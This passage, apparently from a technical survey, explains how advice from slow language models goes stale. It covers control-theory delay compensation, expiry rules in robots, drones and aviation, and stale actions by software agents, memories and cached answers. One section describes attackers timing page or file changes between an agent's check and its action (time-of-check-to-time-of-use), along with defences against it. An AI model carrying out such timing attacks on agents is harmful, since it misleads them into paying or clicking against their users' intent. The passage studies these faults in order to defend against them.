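prediction period ≥ time between updates + computing time

The right-hand side is the greatest age a summary can reach, *L* + *P* from the first section. In CARLA it was 1.94 s. On the NAVSIM benchmark, with summaries 1.5 s old, a version trained to predict only 1 s ahead scored 89.2, while the standard version scored 90.9. Predicting 4 s ahead was also worse, at 89.7.

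These results favour giving a slow language model the slowly changing part of a decision, such as the route or the driving style, while a faster component handles current images and commands. The four chunk methods are harder to transfer to such a model. Real-time chunking needs a chunk at least twice as long as the delay, so a model that takes 2 s would have to plan 4 s of movement, or 200 commands at 50 Hz. A2C2 adds a small correction to a numerical command, so it could adjust the steering angle that results from an instruction such as "overtake", but not the instruction itself.

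Predicting the state at the time of use would be easy to copy, since the program that writes the prompt could include the car's expected position in 2 s. In the example of the two cars 40 m apart, the program would correctly place the rear car 50 m farther along the road. But if it assumed that the front car would hold its speed, it would predict that the gap would still be 40 m. The real gap would be 35.5 m and closing at 6 m/s, because the front car has braked.

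Engineers could also train a fast controller on language advice that is several seconds old, by pairing each moment of a recorded drive with advice generated earlier. None of the studies described here tried this. If it worked, the controller would still need an expiry limit, because training covers only a certain range of ages. Wang and colleagues' system was trained for NAVSIM with summaries 1.0 and 1.5 s old, and its score dropped from 90.9 to 89.4 when the age rose from 1.5 to 2.0 s. The age of the oldest guidance used in training is therefore a sensible upper bound for the limit.

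## How does the problem compare with delay in control engineering?

Control engineers studied delayed information long before language models existed. The earliest reference in *Modified Smith predictor for unstable linear systems* (2025) is a 1947 paper by Yakov Tsypkin on the stability of delayed feedback. They worry less about a single outdated decision than about a series of them. A controller that keeps correcting a machine using old readings can drive it farther from its target, even if each correction is right for the reading it was based on.

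### Why delay makes feedback unstable

A small example is enough to show the effect. Let *x* be a machine's distance from where it should be and *u* the controller's command. At each control step *k*,

*x*(*k*+1) = 1.2*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*)

Without commands, the distance grows by 20% per step. The controller pushes back with 70% of the distance in its latest reading. If that reading is *d* steps old, the command is

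*u*(*k*) = −0.7*x*(*k*−*d*)

With no delay, the two formulas combine into *x*(*k*+1) = 0.5*x*(*k*), so the distance halves at every step. With a delay, engineers look for solutions in which *x* is multiplied by the same number *z* at each step. These numbers are called roots. The system is stable if every root has a size below 1. (Some roots are complex numbers, which correspond to swings from one side to the other.)

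| Delay | Equation for the roots | Size of the largest root | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | *z* − 0.5 = 0 | 0.50 | the distance halves |
| 1 step | *z*² − 1.2*z* + 0.7 = 0 | 0.84 | the machine swings, but the swings die out |
| 2 steps | *z*³ − 1.2*z*² + 0.7 = 0 | 1.06 | the swings grow by about 6% per step |

If something pushes the machine 1 unit off target when the delay is two steps, the controller's readings don't show the push for two steps, and the distance grows to 1.44. The controller then keeps pushing back for two steps after the machine has crossed the target, because its readings still show the machine on the other side. The machine swings to −1.92 at step 8 and to 2.78 at step 13.

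A controller that made smaller corrections would cope with this delay. When the readings are two steps old, any correction between 20% and about 56% of the distance keeps the system stable. But once the readings are five steps old, no fixed percentage keeps it stable.

### Predicting the present from an old reading

The controller can do much better without a newer reading, because it knows which commands it has sent since the old one. Applying the machine's formula twice gives the current distance:

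predicted *x*(*k*) = 1.44*x*(*k*−2) + 1.2*u*(*k*−2) + *u*(*k*−1)

If the formula describes the machine exactly, the prediction is right, and a command of −0.7 times the prediction halves the distance at every step, just as it would without delay.

| Step after the push | No delay | Two-step delay | Two-step delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
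| 3 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.54 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.92 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 2.78 | 0.00 |

Prediction restores stability, but it cannot account for a push that has not yet appeared in a reading. The distance still grows to 1.44 before the controller responds. With a delay of 20 steps (2 s at 0.1 s per step), it would grow to about 38.

The controller also needs the correct age of its reading. If it predicts two steps ahead, the system is unstable when the reading is actually three steps old (largest root 1.09) or only one step old (largest root 1.12). An error in the growth factor does less harm here. The true value is 1.2, but the system remains stable if the controller's formula uses anything from about 0.81 to 1.69.

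Time stamps solve the problem of not knowing how old an estimate is. In *Networked Control Systems*, Hespanha and Mesquita describe networks in which sensors stamp each estimate with the time, relays keep only the newest estimate, and the controller uses the stamp to account for the total delay.

### The Smith predictor

The best-known method of this kind dates from the late 1950s and bears the name of its inventor, O. J. M. Smith. The controller runs two copies of a model of the machine, one with the delay and one without. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, writes the signal that the controller receives as

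feedback = measured output − delayed model output + undelayed model output

If the model and its delay are exact and nothing disturbs the machine, the first two terms cancel and the controller acts on the undelayed model. The delay drops out of the equation that determines stability, although the machine still responds late.

The original Smith predictor would not work on the example above. Li, Shang and Diagne (2026), in *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design*, note that Smith designed it for machines that are stable on their own, and *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) confirms that it cannot stabilise an unstable one. The predictor's model copies continue from their own past states and never restart from a measurement, so the machine and the model drift apart after an unexpected push. In the example with a two-step delay, about 31% of the push would remain uncorrected, and this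 remainder would grow by 20% per step.

Later methods start each prediction from the latest measured state, as the example does. They include Manitius and Olbrot's finite spectrum assignment (1979) and Artstein's more general approach (1982). Both can handle machines that are unstable without control.

Wafi also gives a condition that guarantees stability if the error in the assumed delay is small enough. It applies to linear controllers and machines that are stable by themselves, and it allows less error when the controller responds faster. For a simple controlled system that closes about 63% of the distance to its target in 2 s, it guarantees stability if the delay error is below 2 s. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger error might also be harmless.

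Smith's method assumes a constant delay. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* adapts it to networks by basing the assumed delay on the longest expected delay. A system could make a language model's delay constant by holding each answer until the slowest would have arrived, but then every answer would be as old as the slowest one.

### Decisions with actions still pending

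Researchers in reinforcement learning describe the same problem as a decision process with delay. Their usual framework, the Markov decision process, requires that the current state contain everything relevant to what happens next. An old observation breaks this rule, because the outcome also depends on actions that the program has chosen since. The standard remedy is to make those pending actions part of the state:

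augmented state = last observed state + all actions chosen since

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) credits this idea to Bertsekas (1987) and to Altman and Nain (1992). *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) defines it formally for actions that take effect a fixed number of steps after the program chooses them. In the worked example, the augmented state consists of *x*(*k*−2), *u*(*k*−2) and *u*(*k*−1), the same three numbers the prediction uses.

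*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) cites a 2003 result by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht that this reformulation preserves optimality, so a program that learns from the augmented state can find the best behaviour possible under the delay. That behaviour may still be much worse than the best behaviour without a delay. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that observations older than any in the augmented state are redundant, and that observation and action delays add up. If a model's advice is based on an image that is 2 s old and the machine takes another 0.5 s to act on it, the total delay is 2.5 s.

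The drawback is that the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of pending actions. With five manoeuvres to choose from, four pending actions can form 625 sequences, and 20 can form about 95 trillion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) reports that researchers widely use the method when delays are constant or bounded and the program can store the recent history.

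Pending actions matter for language models too. Suppose a car is driving 10 m/s too slowly. A model receives a request every second, takes 2 s to answer, and each time recommends a speed change that would remove 70% of the error it observed. The first three answers are all based on the original error, so each is to speed up by 7 m/s. Each is reasonable for its own observation, but if the car carries out all three, it ends up 11 m/s too fast. The next answer, also reasonable for its observation, adds another 2.1 m/s because the car was still 3 m/s too slow when the model observed it.

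The program that receives the answers can prevent this, because it has a record of what the car has done since each observation. If it adds the change in each answer to the speed in the observation behind that answer, as recommended earlier, the first three answers all give the same target speed.

### When a command never arrives

In networked control, the controller and the machine communicate over a link that can lose messages. When a command is lost, the machine has to do something without it. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two simplest options, applying no command and repeating the last one. Neither was always better, even for machines as simple as the one in the example. The better option depends on how often messages get lost and how the designer weighs errors against control effort.

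In packetized predictive control, the controller sends the machine a series of future commands in each message, much like the action chunks in the previous section. *Sparse Representations for Packetized Predictive Networked Control* (2013) describes how the machine replaces its stored series with each new one that arrives, then works through those commands until another message gets through.

The worked example shows how the three options differ. The machine starts at a distance of 1. One command arrives and brings it to 0.5, and then the link fails.

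| Messages lost in a row | No command | Last command repeated | Stored future commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −0.82 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −1.68 | 0.06 |

Repeating the last command happens to be the best option for one step and the worst from the second step on. The stored commands keep halving the distance only because nothing disturbs the machine, and they cannot correct for a push that comes after the controller computed them. They also protect the machine only until they run out. The stability theorem in *Sparsely-Packetized Predictive Control by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Nagahara, 2013) assumes that the number of messages lost in a row never exceeds the length of the stored series.

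With either of Schenato's options, above a certain loss rate, no controller that only multiplies the measured state by fixed numbers can keep the machine near its target. For the machine in the example, the limit is 1/1.2², or about 69%, if losses are independent of one another. The limit is higher for a machine that drifts away more slowly. *Feedback Control Goes Wireless* (2018) reports an experiment in which a real upright pendulum, controlled over a wireless link with commands every 20 ms, stayed up even when 75% of the messages were lost.

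Hespanha and Mesquita point out that resending old data is generally not useful in such systems. The same should apply when a request to a language model times out, so the system should send a new request with the current observation instead of repeating the old one.

### Why age is not the same as harm

Age of information, the time since the sender generated the newest message received, depends only on time stamps, so a program can calculate it without interpreting the message. But the harm from acting on a message depends on how much the situation has changed, whether the change affects the decision, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

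In control systems, age often predicts the average error well. Suppose small random disturbances hit the machine in the example at every step. If the average squared error of the controller's estimate is 1 when no message has been lost, it is about 18 after five losses in a row and about 123 after ten. These are averages over many runs, and in any one run the disturbances may have cancelled out.

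Hespanha and Mesquita describe two ways for a sensor to set how much effort it puts into getting a message through. It can calculate how far the receiver's estimate has drifted from its own. If that takes too much computing, it can count the messages lost in a row. Counting losses is like using an expiry limit, while calculating the drift is closer to revalidation.

The pendulum experiment shows that equally old commands can do very different amounts of harm. When the link lost 40 messages in a row, or about 0.8 s of commands, the effect depended heavily on the pendulum's position and the command in force just before the interruption. Recovery usually took 1 to 2 s. The harm from a language model's outdated advice can vary even more. "Stay in this lane" may be harmless after a minute on an empty motorway but dangerous after half a second beside a swerving lorry.

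### Expiry rules in robots and aviation

Engineers nevertheless rely on age limits because they are simple and work for any kind of message. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software, includes ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller*, which receives speed commands for two-wheeled robots. According to its documentation, a command goes stale after 0.5 s by default and the robot then stops. The controller does this by replacing the old command with zero speed, according to the ROS change log. At 1 m/s, a robot could travel half a metre before the limit takes effect.

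One version of ros2_control by default calculates a command's age from the time stamp on the message. That age includes network delay, but it leaves out the time a language model spent thinking if the sending program stamps the command only when the answer is ready. A program that passes on a model's advice should therefore copy the observation time into the stamp. If the model takes 2 s to answer, the default limit would then reject every command, which is right for raw speed commands from a source that slow.

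PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, can take commands from an external computer in its "offboard" mode. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the computer must send at least two messages per second to show that it is still running. The autopilot accepts control only after receiving these messages for more than a second. If they become too infrequent, it waits for a set timeout, then leaves offboard mode and lands or takes another configured safety action.

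This rule detects a lost connection but not necessarily an old command. With the MAVLink protocol, the messages that prove the computer is running also contain the command, but a program could still send the same old target twice a second. With ROS 2, the proof and the command are separate, so a computer can send a target position once and then only the proof that it is running. If a language model got stuck, a program could therefore keep the connection alive and the drone would continue to follow the last target. The developer of *AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a monitoring tool for PX4, warns in a forum post that commands can become stale while the messages remain valid in form. The tool reports such problems but does not take control.

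The Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard that ROS 2 commonly uses, lets engineers set a "lifespan" for each message. JDDS, a Java interface for DDS, describes the lifespan's purpose as avoiding the delivery of "stale" data. A message expires at the sender's time stamp plus the lifespan, which is infinite by default. *Additional_qos_LIFESPAN Issue*, a record from OMG, which maintains the standard, also measures the lifespan from when the sender writes the data.

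Products have not always followed this. On the receiving side, an older version of RTI's DDS software counted the lifespan from the message's arrival, so time in transit did not count. A newer version can count from the sender's time stamp, in which case a message may expire on arrival. But a lifespan only controls what DDS delivers and stores, so it can't stop a program from using a value it has already read.

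Air-traffic control has a more elaborate rule for departures from airports without a control tower. A pilot may receive a departure clearance that is void if the aircraft is not airborne by a certain time. According to the *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, missing that time cancels the permission to depart but not the clearance or the flight plan. The pilot needs a new release before leaving under instrument flight rules. So the route, which changes slowly, stays approved longer than the permission to enter traffic, which depends on other aircraft. The glossary also includes the international definition, under which the clearance stays valid if the aircraft has already begun to comply. Ma and colleagues' car follows the same principle when it completes a lane change after the advice has expired.

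To make sure the pilot's clock also agrees, the FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR* requires a controller who gives a void time to give the current time too, unless the limit is given as a number of minutes. A pilot who misses the void time must report as soon as possible. If air-traffic control hears nothing within 30 minutes of the void time, it treats the aircraft as overdue and begins search and rescue, according to the FAA's *Section 2. Departure Procedures*. A computer system could likewise report each expired advisory instead of silently discarding it, and raise an alarm if no new one follows.

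### Where language-model advice differs

| | Typical delay problem in control | Language-model advice |
|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | short compared with the machine's own changes, or long but known | often longer than traffic takes to change |
| Variability | constant, or random within known limits | depends on the model, the load and the difficulty of the question |
| Model of the system | equations that engineers can measure and test | good for the vehicle itself, poor for people and events around it |
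| Output | a number, such as a force or a speed | usually an intent, such as "overtake" |
| Growth of error with age | usually smooth | often a sudden change from right to wrong |

Engineers can control a chemical process that takes minutes to respond, a much longer delay than a language model's few seconds. They use a Smith predictor, which works because the process changes slowly and the delay is well known. In the worked example, by contrast, the distance doubles in less than four steps, so even a short delay matters. A language model that takes 4 s to respond can choose a route in time, but it is too slow to decide when to brake.

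The variability is harder to handle because a language model's delay varies with the situation. In the laboratory tests described earlier, larger models took longest on hard decisions. Theories that assume independent delays or losses are therefore too optimistic if the model is slowest when the scene is most dangerous. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* allows state-dependent delays in its general definition, but the simple augmented state with a fixed number of pending actions is for constant delays.

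Engineers can still predict part of the situation, mainly the changes that the system itself causes. But in the two-car example, the controller has no equation for whether the driver ahead will brake.

The type of output determines which repairs are possible. A controller can scale down an old steering angle or add a correction to it, but it can't scale down an intent such as "overtake". It can't always apply zero either, because an intent may have no neutral value. The designer then has to choose a fallback.

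An intent also tends to fail all at once. In the worked example, a slightly older reading gives a slightly worse command, so a designer can choose an acceptable loss and calculate the maximum age from it. Advice to cross a junction, by contrast, is right until the light turns red and wrong immediately afterwards. The chance that such advice still holds may fall smoothly with age when averaged over many junctions, but for each car the change is sudden.

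### Which guarantees carry over

If the slow model sets only the fast controller's target, the controller's stability proof still holds. In a linear system, the target does not appear in the equation whose roots determine stability, so an old target cannot make oscillations grow, but it can send the machine smoothly to the wrong place. A monitor that looks for growing oscillations would therefore miss a stale decision, and the system needs a separate check that the target still makes sense.

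This protection ends if the model adjusts how strongly the controller reacts. With fresh readings, the machine in the example is stable for corrections between 20% and 220% of the distance, so a model that chose 10% would make it unstable. Engineers can restrict the model to settings they have already proved safe, but in more complicated machines, even switching between two safe settings can cause instability. The protection also ends if the model keeps setting new targets based on the results of its earlier advice. This creates a second, slower feedback loop, as it did with the car that ended up going too fast.

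Command timeouts apply fully to language models because they work the same way whatever produced the command. They guarantee only that the machine stops using a command after a certain age or a certain period of silence. A stored series of commands protects against a late language model just as it does against a lost message, provided that the series is longer than the longest wait, which the system can limit by giving up on slow requests. But Nagahara's proof of stability also needs equations for the machine, so it does not cover traffic. The Simplex design avoids some of this difficulty because engineers need to prove only that the simple backup controller is safe.

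The limits on delay errors and loss rates do not apply to an LLM's advice, because they assume a controller that follows a known formula, which an LLM does not. Wafi gives a separate condition for neural networks that holds for any constant delay, but it requires a machine that is stable by itself. The network's output must also never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A model that advises staying in lane when the gap is 29.9 m and overtaking when it is 30.1 m breaks this rule, because a tiny change in the input reverses the advice.

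## How does the same fault arise in software agents and stored plans?

A software agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages, messages or files and acts on them, for example by clicking a button or sending a payment. Its decisions can go stale if the page or file changes after the model reads it. The delay may be a second or two between steps of a task, several hours between choosing a restaurant and eating there, or months for an answer that a program stores and reuses.

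### Time of check to time of use

When the delay is short, security researchers call the fault time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. The expired approvals that Shraga and colleagues studied are an example. In the classic case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open the file at a certain path, then opens whatever it finds there. Because a path is only a name, it can come to point to another file between the two steps, and the program then opens a file that it never checked.

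Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe two remedies that operating systems offer. A program can get a handle to the file itself at the start and use that handle for everything else, so a later change of name doesn't matter. Or it can check and use the file in a single operation, which programmers call atomic, leaving no gap in which a change could occur.

Most changes that make an agent's decision stale are ordinary. A colleague moves a meeting, a shop updates a price, or an advertisement loads late and pushes a button down the page. An attacker who controls the page or file can make the same kind of change and time it to fall between the agent's check and its action.

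If ordinary changes arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 per second, a gap of 1.7 s contains a change about 16% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 s about 0.7% of the time. Shortening the gap need not reduce an attacker's chances in the same proportion, because the attacker chooses when to make the change.

### Three defences for agents that use tools

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this fault in agents that use software tools, such as functions that read a calendar or send a message. They started with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat services and removed those that tested a different kind of attack or needed only one tool call, which left 66. They judged by hand that 56 of these could go wrong because one call reads something and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

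They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State monitoring stops the agent and alerts the user when it is about to complete a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o decides in advance which pairs are risky, from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the tasks' reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
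- Tool fusion joins a risky pair into one call. In the chat tasks, it cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 s.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is about eight runs falling to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also far below the 83% of tasks (55 of 66) that had vulnerable plans, so the two figures evidently measure different things. Both count opportunities for the fault, not how often an agent would act on something that had really changed.

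Tool fusion is the most convincing of the three, but it works by removing the model from between the check and the action. That is fine for "pay the bill if the balance is above €500", because a program can test the balance. If the agent has to read an email and judge whether the bill is genuine, the model still has to think between reading and paying. The fused call could still repeat the parts of the check that a program can do, such as confirming that the amount and account number have not changed since the model read them.

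### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

Stale decisions are even harder to prevent on a web page than in a file system. Browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while the program decides, and people would not want one, since modern pages load and update continuously. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent picks a place to click on the *Forbes* homepage. An advertisement then loads over part of that area, and the click opens the advertiser's site.

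Jiang and colleagues sort the changes that can make a browser agent's decision stale into three kinds. The page's layout can change. The data can change while the layout stays the same, as when a price rises above the user's limit just before the agent confirms a purchase. Or something can expire, such as a one-time code. The researchers built test pages with all three kinds of change and found the fault widespread among ten open-source browser agents.

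The proposed remedy is a form of revalidation. While the model plans, a monitor records every change to the page's structure, attributes and layout. Just before the agent acts, a validator checks this record. If nothing relevant has changed, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the validator cancels it and tells the user what changed. This cuts the time in which the page can change unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

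The method should work best for layout changes, which always show up in the page. But a code can expire without changing the page, and a price can rise in the shop's database before the page shows it. In those cases only the shop can make the final check, for instance by refusing an order whose price no longer matches.

Cancelling is also unnecessary if the agent could have clicked somewhere else instead. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) propose three responses to a change: keep the pending action, update its details, or ask the model again. In one test, an agent must click a moving balloon. The decision to click the balloon stays right, but the position goes out of date, like the braking force in advice to follow a car. When the agent clicked where the balloon had been at the start of the model call, it never hit at speeds of 4 pixels per second or more. When a program updated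 the position just before the click, the agent hit every time, although the model took just as long to answer.

An agent's response time alone doesn't explain why it fails. Chen and Wang separate four failures:

- Missed: the relevant sign disappears before the agent observes it.
- Stale: a newer observation is available, but the agent decides from an older one.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it reaches the page.
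- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

Updating a position fixes the second failure but not the third, where the change comes after the last chance to update. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) uses a broader definition of a stale action that covers both. The paper also describes the opposite error of observing too early, when a page is still loading and the observation will soon be out of date.

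To isolate the effect of time, Chen and Wang gave an agent the same changing observations on the same schedule in two conditions. The agent succeeded 96% of the time when the chance to respond stayed open until it acted, but only 29% of the time when the chance could close.

### Decisions that wait for hours

When a decision waits for hours, news of a change has to arrive while there is still time to choose differently. A check in the last tenth of a second may come too late. For example, a diner who learns about a power cut at the restaurant's door may find that the other restaurant is full.

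Merimi and colleagues, whose dinner example opened the discussion of stale decisions, describe each decision by six times:

| Time | In the dinner example |
|---|---|
| Someone writes the evidence | by 13:05 |
| The system last verifies it | by 13:05 |
| The model decides | 13:05 |
| Last chance to revise | 19:00 |
| The user acts | 20:30 |
| The outcome becomes known | from 20:30 |

The grid operator's notice appeared at 18:40, 20 minutes before the last chance to revise. The assistant could still have switched to the second restaurant if anything had connected the notice to the dinner.

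Merimi and colleagues make this connection with a decision ledger, a stored record of every decision that can still change. Each entry contains the choice, the alternatives, the times, the evidence and some background facts. When a new notice appears, a search program that needs no language model compares it with all open entries and attaches it to the three that match best. At the last chance to revise, the language model reads the entry with its attached notices and keeps or changes the choice. If no notices have arrived, the choice stands without another call to the model.

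The hard part is recognising which notices matter. The notice about the power cut mentioned only the Gorran substation, not the restaurant or its district. Merimi and colleagues therefore have a model write "watch conditions" when the decision is made, which are three to eight descriptions of events that would spoil the plan. They name everything the plan depends on, including the substation, and leave out what the user doesn't need, such as the tram line to the district, because this user is walking. The validity conditions in the driving systems have a similar purpose, but a program tests those against sensor readings, whereas watch conditions only help to find news that a model then has to judge.

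The ledger can fail because the news doesn't arrive or because the model misjudges it. A formula for accuracy separates the two:

accuracy = (1 − π) × *K* + π × [ρ*S* + (1 − ρ)*L*]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | share of decisions that should change |
| *K* | share of sound decisions that the model keeps |
| ρ | share of decisive news that reaches its decision |
| *S* | chance that the model switches when the decisive news arrives |
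| *L* | chance that it switches when the decisive news does not arrive |

Suppose half of all decisions should change, and the model changes those exactly when the decisive news arrives, which happens 90% of the time. A model that also keeps 90% of its sound decisions is right 90% of the time overall, while one that keeps only 40% of them is right 65% of the time with the same news.

### When news makes a sound decision worse

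Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on 128 fictional decisions, half of which should change. The decisive notice could name the chosen option, something that option openly depended on, a local nickname for that dependency, or something further upstream, such as the substation. Each decision also received misleading notices. The traps in the table are notices about things that appear in an entry's background facts but don't affect the plan.

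| What the search compares with the news | Decisive notices delivered | Traps delivered (of 96) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Name of the chosen option | 25% | 0 | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Request and evidence | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
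| The same, plus watch conditions instead | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| No search: every notice goes to every decision | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Claude's accuracy rose with the share of decisive news that arrived. The other two models gained much less because they also abandoned sound decisions. Both did best with watch conditions, but the advantage over using all the background facts was clear only for Ministral, and the pooled difference across all three models could be due to chance. Claude also wrote the watch conditions for all three, so a system built only on a small model might do worse.

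In a further test, Merimi and colleagues gave each model only news that was relevant to its choice but didn't justify changing it. The table shows how many sound decisions each model kept, out of 16 per row.

| News | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruption that ends before the activity | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A disruption that starts after the activity | 0% | 31% | 100% |
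| A disruption to something the user doesn't need | 25% | 62% | 100% |
| Harmless news | 50% | 69% | 100% |

The two weaker models seem to react to the announcement of a disruption without checking its dates, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore changes not in effect during the activity. Asking such a model again can therefore replace a good decision with a worse one.

A simple rule can compare dates without a language model. In the set of 75 decisions from the first section, removing notices about disruptions that would start after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at 97.3% and 98.7%. The gain amounts to only five decisions, but the rule takes almost no computation.

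A model can also be right by luck. In the dinner example, a search on the request and evidence did not find the notice about the substation. Ministral still switched to the other restaurant because of unrelated news, and the test counted its answer as correct. When it received all 30 notices, including the one about the substation, it stayed with the restaurant that would have no power.

The ledger reduces the unprotected waiting time from seven hours and 25 minutes to an hour and a half but cannot eliminate it, because news after 19:00 comes too late to change the dinner. The ledger can also miss a dependency that nobody recorded, and it accepts notices without verifying them. A false closure notice could therefore make it drop a sound decision, so Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying sources and asking the user to confirm important changes. Real news would also be longer and vaguer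 than their fictional notices.

### Reusing plans while the model checks them

A system can also store a plan and reuse it later in similar situations. The household robots in *AgenticCache* store pairs of consecutive steps. For example, after GPT-5 had a robot grasp an object, 59.7% of the time it next had the robot put the object into a container. The robot looks up the likely next step in a small table and starts on it without waiting for the model.

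Each entry in the table includes the range of conditions in which the pair has occurred before, such as how many objects the robot was holding. The robot discards the entries whose ranges don't fit and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = times this step has followed the last one × share of the times the model confirmed it

Meanwhile, the model works out in the background what the robot should do. If its answer matches a step the robot has already taken or started, the entry gains weight. If not, the entry loses weight and the robot immediately switches to the model's plan, provided the robot can carry it out.

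Immediately replacing the plan in progress helped more than updating the table for next time. In a transport task, robots with a fixed table succeeded 24% of the time, and robots with the full system succeeded 70.7% of the time. About 35 percentage points of the gain came from replacing the plan and about 12 from updating the table.

But the correction can also be stale, because the model's answer is based on the situation when its call began. When the table had no suitable entry, robots in three of the four test environments waited 9 to 29 s for an answer. If a background call takes about as long, the robot may drop a plan that fits the current situation for one that fitted the situation up to half a minute earlier. Testing whether the robot can carry out the new plan rules out only impossible plans. Checking the model's answer against the current state, as a car does before a lane change,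 would be a sensible addition.

The delay may also explain why, early in the runs, a version using the faster GPT-5-mini matched what GPT-5 would have done at that moment more often than a version using GPT-5 itself. Later, GPT-5's better answers outweighed its slowness. Even then, the robots followed a different plan from GPT-5's in roughly a quarter of frames. They still completed 93% of tasks, compared with 90% for robots that waited for the model at each step, so many of the differences must have been harmless.

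Stored steps cause more trouble when robots share a space. Two robots can each follow a stored step and try to use the same cutting board, and the conflict may not be corrected until several steps later.

### How long outdated memories stay in use

Many agents save what they learn, such as a worked solution or an answer that took several steps to find, in long-term memory. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), few systems check a memory in a separate step before it can influence the agent, and most rely on the search for relevant memories to filter out bad ones.

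Some systems use votes instead. A memory gains a point when it helps and loses one when it doesn't, and the system removes it when its score falls to zero. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Steps into One* why this works badly once the facts change. Suppose a memory has given 200 correct answers, and a change then makes it wrong 75% of the time. Its score falls by an average of half a point per check, so it stays in use for about 400 more checks. If the change makes it wrong only 25% of the time, its score keeps rising, and the system will probably never remove it.

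They recommend a score that counts failures more heavily and cannot store up credit. It rises with each failure, falls with each success and never drops below zero, and the system removes the memory when the score passes a threshold. The weights come from how often the memory fails when it is sound and when it is outdated. For rates of 5% and 25%,

weight of a failure / weight of a success = ln(0.25 / 0.05) / ln(0.95 / 0.75) ≈ 7

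With these weights, the score of a sound memory tends to fall by 0.6 points per check (0.05 × 7 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.6), and that of an outdated one tends to rise by 1 point (0.25 × 7 − 0.75 × 1 = 1). The rule can detect the change in about 41 checks while wrongly removing a sound memory only about once in 160,000 checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested such rules with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about a collection of facts that the researchers edited during the test. At the end, 50% and 47% of the 156 outdated memories were still in use under two vote-counting rules, compared with 2% under the weighted score. After becoming outdated, memories were used about 4,000 times on average under either voting rule and 67 times under the weighted score. The voting rules come from two published systems, ExpeL and ACE, but the researchers simplified them to one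 vote per checked answer, so the originals may behave differently.

A system can do even better if it is notified of each change, because it can then delete the affected memories immediately. The table shows the number of outdated answers per 10,000 questions when some notifications go missing.

| Changes announced | Deletion only | Deletion and weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
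| None | 810 | 66 |

The weighted score requires an exact way to check answers. A database or a software test can provide one, but advice about a restaurant is harder to score.

Removing memories quickly isn't always best either. In a test with real changes to the public database Wikidata, only 3.3% of the answers in a typical group of questions changed per year. The voting rules gave three times as many outdated answers as one of the stricter systems, but their overall accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Using most of the memories they kept was still better than having a small model reason from scratch. How strictly a system should remove memories therefore depends on what it would do without them, just as a car's expiry limit depends on its fallback.

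### Expiry limits for stored answers

Many chat services store whole answers and reuse them for similar questions. *PACE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that answers customers' questions in a car showroom. The robot uses a list of keywords to flag questions about prices, promotions and stock as volatile, and it can set an expiry limit on the answers or refuse to store them.

The researchers tested this with 105 volatile questions and 104 planned changes to the right answers.

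| Rule for volatile answers | Stale answers | Answers from storage | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 86.0% | 96.6% | 0.17 s |
| 1 hour | 55.4% | 63.8% | 0.25 s |
| 15 minutes | 30.0% | 32.2% | 0.36 s |
| Never stored | 0% | none | 0.48 s |

Shorter time limits on stored answers helped because the robot used storage less often. If the stale answers all came from storage, around nine in ten stored answers were stale under every limit, so a shorter limit did not make them more reliable. Once a change was older than the limit, the old answers had expired and the share of stale answers dropped to zero.

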